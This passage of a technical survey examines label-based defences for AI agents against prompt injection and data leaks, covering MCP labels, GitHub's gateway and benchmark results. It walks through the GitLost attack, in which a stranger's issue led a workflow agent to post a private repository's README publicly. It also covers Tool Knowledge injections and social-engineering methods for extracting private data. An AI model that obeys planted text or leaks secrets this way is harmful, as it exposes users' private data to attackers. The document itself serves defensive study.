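| Part of the call | Where its label comes from | Integrity | Who may read it |
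|---|---|---|---|
| the whole call, `$` | explicit | untrusted | everyone |
| team, channel and content type | inherited from the whole call | untrusted | everyone |
| message text, `$.arguments.content` | explicit | trusted | two named users |

The whole call is labeled public even though it contains text that only two people may read. This top label makes sense as the label of the decision to make the call, which Kolluri and colleagues separate from the labels of the arguments. It cannot be the join of the labels of all the call's parts, because that join would not be public.

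A policy therefore has to read each label from the right part of the call. Microsoft's policy for this tool checks the integrity of the whole call, but checks the permitted readers of the message text alone. If it read both labels from the whole call, it would treat the data as public and allow the announcement to be posted in any channel.

The channel's identifier inherits the label "untrusted", which means a stranger may have influenced where the message goes. The policy does not check this label, but it compares the channel's members with the permitted readers. An attacker who diverts the message to a larger channel therefore only triggers a question to the user.

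If the top label were left out, the published rule would give the whole call the label of the message text, and the call would count as trusted. The policy allows every call from a trusted context, so it would let the message go to any channel without comparing the readers. A client using this format should therefore always label the call explicitly.

Labels on results let a server report what a tool did in a particular run. A search tool could label its result trusted when it searched only an internal database, and untrusted when it also searched the web. But the client has to rely on the server to label results correctly. A malicious server could mark its own text as trusted, just as it could supply a false hint about what a tool does.

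Servers can send policies in the same way. When a client asks which tools a server offers, the server can attach a policy to each tool, either as program text or as a reference to a well-known policy. Older clients ignore the field and keep working. This makes adoption easier, but a user who connects one to a server with good labels and policies gets no protection from either.

The format is not part of the MCP standard. Its labels use the name `com.github.ifc/labels`, and in mid-2026 Microsoft said only that it would work with the MCP community towards a proposal. The draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity annotations is a separate effort that also aims to give MCP a standard way to label data.

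A common field would be only part of a standard, because two servers can use the same message format and still describe readers differently. GitHub's MCP server marks data as "private" without naming readers, while the Teams example lists readers by their Microsoft user IDs. If an agent reads a private repository and then tries to post about it in a Teams channel, the client has to find out who can read the repository and match those GitHub accounts to Teams users before it can apply the permitted-flow rule.

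### Tools that nobody labeled

Developers will forget some labels, so the default matters. Microsoft has described Agent Framework's default in two different ways. In the release post, Microsoft says that the software treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive label, and asks users whether the default should be stricter. In a version of the documentation from three weeks later, the default for unlabeled tool results is untrusted and public. Microsoft may have changed the default in between, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

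The documentation is also unclear about how unlabeled tools are handled. In one place it applies the default to any result without a label, but in another it says that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined labels of its inputs. Under the second rule, an unlabeled `read_file` call from a fresh context would return trusted, public data, as in the release post. A developer can check which rule applies by running an unlabeled tool and looking at the label on its result.

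The table shows how a missing label would affect the triage agent under three defaults. It uses the limits in Microsoft's sample, where `write_file` cannot run in an untrusted context and `post_comment` accepts only public data. As in the sample, the software does not hide untrusted results from the model.

| Default | Missing label on `read_issue` (public repository) | Missing label on `read_file` (private file) |
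|---|---|---|
| (T,L), trusted and public | a stranger's issue can trigger `write_file` | the agent can publish the file |
| (U,L), untrusted and public | none, since the default happens to be right | the agent can publish the file but cannot use it to correct a typo |
| (U,H), untrusted and private | the agent cannot answer the issue | the agent cannot use the file to correct a typo |

With the first default, one missing label can weaken both checks, because a single unlabeled tool may return both strangers' text and private data. The documentation says its own default "fails closed rather than open", which is true only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label `read_file`, the software treats the secrets file as public, and the planted-issue attack works just as it would without confidentiality labels.

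The untrusted and private default is the only one of the three that prevents a forgotten label from causing a leak or a hijacking through these two tools. But it also interrupts legitimate work, because one unlabeled calculator or clock would make the whole context untrusted and private, and the agent would then have to ask before most useful actions. Tired users may then approve everything, or the developer may turn the checks off.

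Developers are also more likely to notice errors caused by a strict default. If it blocks a legitimate reply, someone complains and the developer adds the missing label. An agent with a wrong lenient default works normally until an attacker exploits the mistake or a reply happens to expose it. This favours the strict default, at least for an agent that handles secrets. Developers can choose it in Agent Framework by setting `default_confidentiality` to private and `default_integrity` to untrusted, and a dry run would show which harmless tools still need labels.

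### Integrity filtering without secrecy enforcement

GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already described how a hijacked agent could collect credentials and then upload them to the web or hide them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first countermeasure was to run the agent in a container behind a firewall. The firewall can block an upload to an unknown website, but a public comment goes to GitHub itself. A feature called safe outputs also limits what an agent can export, but a workflow that answers issues needs permission to comment.

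GitHub's gateway already removed items whose integrity was below the workflow's minimum level. According to GitHub's reference documentation, the minimum for a public repository is "approved" if the owner doesn't set one. The gateway logs the author, the tool and the reason for each removal, so a maintainer can find out why a bug report never reached the agent.

Private repositories get no automatic minimum, and everything in them counts as at least "approved" unless a maintainer has marked it otherwise.

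The filter also covers GitHub data that a workflow fetches in setup steps before the agent starts, but there it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. It does not apply the lists of blocked users and refusal labels, so an issue that a maintainer has marked "do-not-automate" could still reach a setup step.

In mid-2026, GitHub's agent software still had secrecy tags but no secrecy check comparable to its integrity filtering. GitHub Next listed leaks across repositories among the problems that integrity filtering cannot prevent.

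### GitLost

On 7 July 2026, the security company Noma Security published an example of such a leak, which it named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. It started when someone assigned an issue, and it could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. It answered with a public comment. The data moved in three steps:

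1. The agent read a stranger's issue in a public repository, which gave it the context label (U,L).
2. Text in the issue led it to read the README, or introductory file, of a private repository. The context label became (U,H).
3. The agent posted the contents of that file as a comment under the public issue.

Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports.

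The permitted-flow rule would have refused the third step, because anyone can read a public comment but only some people may read the private file. GitHub's own write rule would also have refused it, because a public issue lacks the private repository's secrecy tag. The trusted-action rule would have blocked the comment too, but it would also block legitimate replies to strangers.

Integrity filtering could have prevented the first step, because at the default minimum for public repositories the gateway removes issues from outsiders. Neither news report gives the minimum level in Noma's workflow. Noma may have lowered it, or the issue may have come from an account that GitHub counted as a member of the organisation. Another possibility is that the text reached the model by a route that the filter does not cover.

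The two reports differ on the cause. SiliconANGLE describes GitLost as a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows and a sign of a structural problem, since anything an agent reads can act as an instruction. Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions and a model guardrail that Noma could bypass through its wording.

GitHub's documentation gives the second account some support. *Using at Scale in Organizations* says workflows need explicit authentication to read other repositories, and the FAQ adds that this requires an access token covering those repositories. Someone in the organisation therefore has to grant the access deliberately.

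But an owner may have a good reason to grant that access, for instance if a triage agent needs private code to explain a bug. Because the software did not enforce secrecy, that owner had to either withhold the code or rely on the model to keep it private. A more cautious configuration would have avoided this leak, but the missing check was a design gap that GitHub had already acknowledged.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub knew Noma would publish but had not yet replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub had also not added the warning about sharing keys between repositories that Noma had proposed for the documentation. Ordinary code can prevent the leak by comparing who can see a comment with who is allowed to read a file. The Next Web reported that the flaw has no fix in code, but that may be true only of the hijacking, since no patch can guarantee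 that a model ignores planted instructions.

### Secrecy checks since July 2026

GitHub's gateway had a rule for outputs before GitLost became public. In April, GitHub described two kinds of policy for the servers behind the gateway. One limits what the agent may read from a server, and the other, called write-sink, marks a server as an output and lists the secrecy tags it accepts.

This is nominally a confidentiality check, but it blocks little under GitHub's recommended settings. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* says that if the agent may read one private repository, the output should accept that repository's tag, and if the agent may read all repositories, it should accept every tag. The list of accepted tags therefore follows from what the agent may read, and the check passes whether the agent's comment ends up in a private or a public repository. A March code change by GitHub (2026) accordingly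 calls write-sink a "passthrough" that lets data flow to other servers.

A copy of the gateway's documentation from 12 July shows two stricter defaults:

- If the workflow's own repository is public, the gateway restricts the agent to public repositories.
- The gateway enforces "sink visibility" on outputs, which means that it takes into account whether an output is public.

The first default would have stopped GitLost at the second step by preventing the agent from reading the private file. The second default is closer to the permitted-flow rule.

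GitHub seems to have begun enforcing secrecy by default in July 2026. Version 1.14.0 of its *MCP Gateway Specification*, current in late May, based its policy for GitHub content on integrity alone. By 12 July, GitHub had merged *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), which lets owners opt out of the new protections and refers to them as part of version 1.15.0. A workflow that runs an older version of the gateway would still lack them. The tests listed in the change cover how the software reads and applies the new setting, not whether an attempted leak fails. The change does not mention GitLost, so it is unclear whether Noma's report prompted the protections.

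Owners can exempt particular servers from the visibility check or switch off both protections for the whole workflow. GitHub's strict mode permits only the first of these options.

Neither option suits a project whose agent needs private code to understand a public bug report. Exempting a server still leaves the agent restricted to public repositories, and the full opt-out also removes the check on what the agent may publish. The gateway has a separate switch for the read restriction, so an operator who configures the gateway directly could lift that restriction and keep the check on publishing. The agent could then read the private code, and the gateway would still have to check each public comment the agent tried to post.

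## What the benchmark tests measured

Most published results for label-tracking agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank account and the chat program Slack. These four settings contain 97 user tasks, such as summarising emails or paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out.

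Costa and colleagues ran each user task with every injection task from the same setting. They used the Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions for a particular series of calls. This is the strongest version of the attack that had worked best against GPT-4o on the benchmark's leaderboard. They counted how many of the attackers' goals the agent carried out and, in separate runs without attacks, how many user tasks it completed.

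### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The main results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The last four columns give the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
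| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The counts of zero successful attacks depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the basic agent with checks and 3 against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and counted none as successes. Some were scoring errors, because AgentDojo counted an attack as successful once the agent requested a forbidden tool, even though the policy then blocked the call. In others the attack worked, but it did something the policies allow, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, or it only changed the wording of an answer. The zeros therefore mean that no attack achieved anything the policies were written to prevent. The same inspection lowered the unprotected agent's count from 160 to 152.

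FIDES without checks still let 21 attacks through, because the model could reveal an untrusted variable and then continue as usual. Tool Filter, a defence in which the model starts by discarding the tools it doesn't expect to need, let 20 through. A simpler version of FIDES that could never reveal a variable had no successful injections even without checks, but it completed less than half of the tasks in every setting except banking.

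The paper's main result is that FIDES with checks completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks. This is a fair comparison of two protected agents, but it doesn't show how much protection reduces task completion. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent without checks completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The gap was smaller with o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, where the unprotected agent completed 84% and FIDES completed 61%.

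Some of this loss is intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The trusted-action rule is meant to stop this when a stranger may have written the file. To estimate how much of the loss FIDES could avoid, Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the planner must read hidden data to choose its next step. Ideally, FIDES should complete every task in which the planner doesn't have to read that data, including tasks that need a quarantined model.

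| Setting | Tasks that need no hidden data for planning | FIDES with GPT-4o | FIDES with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The paper concludes that FIDES approaches the ideal with better models. This is true for banking and Slack, where o1 is within three points of this rough ceiling, but in the workspace it is still 30 points short. Many of the failures the researchers inspected happened because the model mixed up variable names or made needless calls.

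The completion rates are slightly inflated. The version of FIDES that can't reveal variables should fail every task that requires reading untrusted text, yet it completed some of them. In one travel task it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task it had to find the price of a New Year's gift, and it guessed correctly because only one payment was dated 1 January. Other tasks count as complete if the agent does nothing, so an agent that gives up for lack of information passes them.

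### Why travel tasks lost so little

The basic agent completed 73.0% of travel tasks with checks and 70.0% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Many of these tasks use tools, such as those for sending email and creating calendar events, that follow the "either" policy. These tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they disclose nothing to people who shouldn't see it, and they made no such disclosures here. After reading strangers' hotel reviews, the agent could no longer pass the trusted-action rule, but it could still pass the permitted-flow rule. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o had trouble using variables, and because hiding the reviews brought little benefit.

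This is the closest the experiments come to comparing two labels with one. An agent with a single "tainted" mark would have set it after reading the first review and then refused the email or calendar event. That is an inference from the policies, because neither Costa and colleagues nor Kolluri and colleagues ran such an agent. Their results therefore don't measure how many more tasks an agent can finish with the second label.

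### Labels chosen to fit the attacks

AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. For instance, if an attack in the benchmark is placed in the body of any email, the bodies of all emails are untrusted. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline, and it does separate the quality of the checks from the quality of the labels. But it also guarantees that no attack arrives in text labeled trusted. In a real deployment, someone has to predict where attacks will come from, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often that person would be wrong.

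Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing this because they assigned RTBAS labels according to what each application does, without looking at the individual test cases. They report that RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policy. In one workspace case, however, text written by the user contained a possible injection, which the software didn't track because the text was labeled trusted. One case among 629 combinations of task and attack is too few to give a usable error rate, but the FIDES labels rule out this kind of failure by construction.

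The attacks were also fixed in advance. This matters less for label checks than for defences that try to recognise malicious text, since rewording an issue does not change its label. An attacker who knew the policies could still look for harmful actions they permit, such as placing an untrusted link in a summary that a trusted context sends out. AgentDojo's injection tasks predate FIDES, so they were not designed to find such gaps.

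### Counting the approvals a person has to give

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier papers measured the drawbacks of labels and overlooked their main benefit, which is that an agent needs less human supervision. An agent without labels should not act entirely on its own if security matters, and products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before risky calls. A test that allows the unlabeled agent unlimited human help and the labeled agent none will make the labeled agent look worse.

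They therefore count approvals. For a run τ, let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls that do not comply with the policy, each of which needs a person's consent. For *n* tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ, the two measures are

- approval load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completed
- completion within *k* approvals = the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completed with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*

The agent without labels has to ask before every consequential call. The agents with labels ask only when a call fails its check. All of them ran AgentDojo's user tasks without attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve each call. The results for o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025, were as follows:

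| Agent | Approval load, o3-mini | Completed without approval, o3-mini | Approval load, GPT-5 | Completed without approval, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, adding basic labels cut approvals by a third, and the agent could still complete 62.5% of tasks with a person's help. FIDES and Prudentia reduced approvals further. Prudentia with GPT-5 needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, partly because it asks a person to endorse a text once instead of approving each call that follows.

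The approval load is a flawed measure on its own because it leaves out failed tasks. An agent that completes a difficult task with one approval adds more to its load than an agent that abandons the task. This helps explain why FIDES with GPT-5 seems no better than basic labels, at 41.3 approvals against 40.4, although it completed more tasks (78.9% against 72.3%). In most failed runs, the agent kept requesting calls that the checks refused. The researchers reasonably expect a person to notice this and stop the agent, but that person would still have received some of the requests before then. The share of tasks completed without any approval avoids both problems.

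The right measure depends on what someone would use without labels. Compared with an agent that asks before every consequential call, labels raise the share of tasks the agent can finish alone from 24% to 50% or more with o3-mini. But they lower the share of tasks completed compared with an agent that runs unattended and relies on the model's own resistance to injection. A bank would probably compare labels with the agent that asks, while someone sorting a private reading list would probably compare them with the unattended one.

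### How much depends on the model

Prudentia did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o. It completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and its approval load was three times as high (23.8 against 7.8). GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and Prudentia gives its planner more to reason about. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the share of tasks completed without approval by 30 percentage points for Prudentia, but only 5 for the basic agent with labels. Better models seem to help most when the agent plans with the rules in mind, and can do little for an agent whose context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads anything.

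GPT-5, the newest model in these Microsoft experiments, is more than a year old. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o far more often than Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5, so the 152 successful injections probably overstate the danger to an unprotected agent today. GPT-4o also handled variables badly, so FIDES would probably reduce task completion less with a current model than it did in these tests.

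Extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents with basic labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, depending on the setting. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs. They suggest that training the model on Prudentia's instructions would shorten both the prompts and the runs.

### Browser tasks in WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues for agents that operate a web browser. WASP uses simulated copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, while a post or issue on the page contains one of 21 attacker goals, written either as plain instructions or inside a link. This gives 84 test cases, 48 on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

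Prudentia replaced everything that users had written on the page with variables, while buttons and other parts of the site stayed visible as trusted data. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from its task at all, even if the attacker's goal was never reached. Across four models, from GPT-4o to o4-mini, the results were:

| Measure | Basic agent | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
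| Successful attacks, GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Average approvals per task | 1.0–3.7 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, GitLab | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Tasks completed, Reddit | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

On WASP, protection did not reduce task completion and often increased it. With o3-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because the planted instructions no longer distracted the model. But WASP is close to an ideal case for this design. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so Prudentia never had to reveal a variable. A request to upvote only the posts that report a bug would have been much harder. The tests also used only the trusted-action rule, so they provide no evidence about confidentiality labels.

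### RTBAS and SPA on AgentDojo

Tests of RTBAS, which removes parts of the conversation that seem irrelevant before the model responds, also measured how much integrity checks reduce task completion. Zhong and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and skipped every call that the policy forbade, without asking anyone. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when a language model chose the relevant parts, and 7.4% fewer when a small neural network did. Completion rates were much lower on the Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds there, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without a person's consent.

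The RTBAS abstract gives a more favorable figure, a loss of only 2% under attack. That figure compares RTBAS with an unprotected agent that is also under attack, and attacks make an unprotected agent complete fewer tasks. In the FIDES experiments, for example, the unprotected basic agent completed 93.3% of Slack tasks without attacks and 67.6% under attack. The loss without attacks is the better guide to everyday use, since most text that agents read is harmless. RTBAS also took about twice as long per task in the banking setting, at 8.7 or 9.7 seconds compared with 4.4.

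SPA, from August 2026, tracks both labels and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Girrens and Wang tested it with the Tool Knowledge attack on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version whose tasks span several requests. With label checks, the attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ. SPA's planner also contributes to these low rates because it never sees tool results, so planted text cannot change the plan.

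When there was no attack, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks with the checks off but only 29.0% with them on. On AgentDojo-MQ, its completion rate fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the integrity checks, because many ordinary tasks pass an outsider's data to a tool that requires trusted input. SPA's design also makes each refusal more likely to leave a task unfinished. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can try something else. SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner revise it, so that an attacker cannot use the rejections to steer a new plan.

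### Tests of secrecy

The AgentDojo and WASP results above mainly measure integrity. The FIDES policies checked who may read a message, but FIDES hid only untrusted data in variables, so the tests don't measure how much work an agent could do if it hid secrets as well.

Zhong and colleagues tested confidentiality separately, on 37 cases they wrote about payments, flight bookings and shopping. The cases involve no attacker. The agent already holds private details, such as a card number or a list of past orders, and the user asks for something that may require them. A good system should ask the user before it discloses private data and should not ask otherwise.

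| System | Cases with a needless question | Cases where it should have asked but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS, language model as screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, neural network as screener | 6 | 4 |

These counts come from the published percentages. The paper's written definitions of the two error rates appear to be swapped, so the counts use the meanings implied by its discussion. When RTBAS failed to ask the user, it left out the private data and continued, so the user got a worse result but no private data leaked.

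Zhong and colleagues also used the same cases for a rare check of the labels themselves. For each tool call, they compared the kinds of private data the software identified with their own judgement. The language model got the exact set right 70.0% of the time and the neural network 57.3%. Assuming that every call discloses every kind of data was right 56.7% of the time, so the neural network was barely better than that. These figures are a first indication at best, because there were only 37 cases and the system's own designers wrote them all.

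Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested secrecy against someone who is actively trying to obtain private data. Their paper, from September 2026, concerns confidentiality alone. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She plants no hidden instructions and simply deals with the agent as any outsider could, using one of three methods:

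- She shares a document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, so that writing about Mark looks like ordinary teamwork.
- She shares a page that mixes true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to tidy it. The entries that the agent refuses to delete reveal which ones are true.
- She makes the request through one channel and has the agent disclose the answer through another, so that the agent doesn't connect the two.

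The researchers tried these methods on a defence from earlier work, a detailed prompt that tells the agent to check who is asking and to get consent from the person concerned before sharing anything. With this defence, the agent leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items under the attacks the defence was designed to stop, and between 43.8% and 75.6% under the new ones. The procedure was sound, but the model started it only when it recognised a request for information, and Emily's requests did not look like requests for information.

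FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, labels private records by owner, and software outside the model inspects every attempt to write or share something. Across tests with eight attacks, it leaked at most 3.3% of the items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. Leakage through the shared-document method fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage through the tidying method was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

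These results support a separate confidentiality check more directly than anything in AgentDojo. Emily is an outsider, so a trusted-action rule could have stopped the agent from acting on her request, but it would also have stopped every legitimate reply to an outsider. FlowSeal instead checks what the reply would disclose. It uses a language model at one point in this check, where a separate call that never sees the conversation compares the proposed text with the protected records. This lets the agent write harmless messages after it has read a secret, which a simple context label would forbid, but the model's comparison can be wrong.

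In the tidying method, the agent never writes down a secret but leaks it through its choice of what to delete. Explicit secrecy permits this kind of leak. FlowSeal's success against the method suggests that software can catch some of these leaks in practice, even though the formal guarantee does not cover them.

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on such attacks one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. They acknowledge that an injection could make an agent give out private information without triggering FlowSeal.
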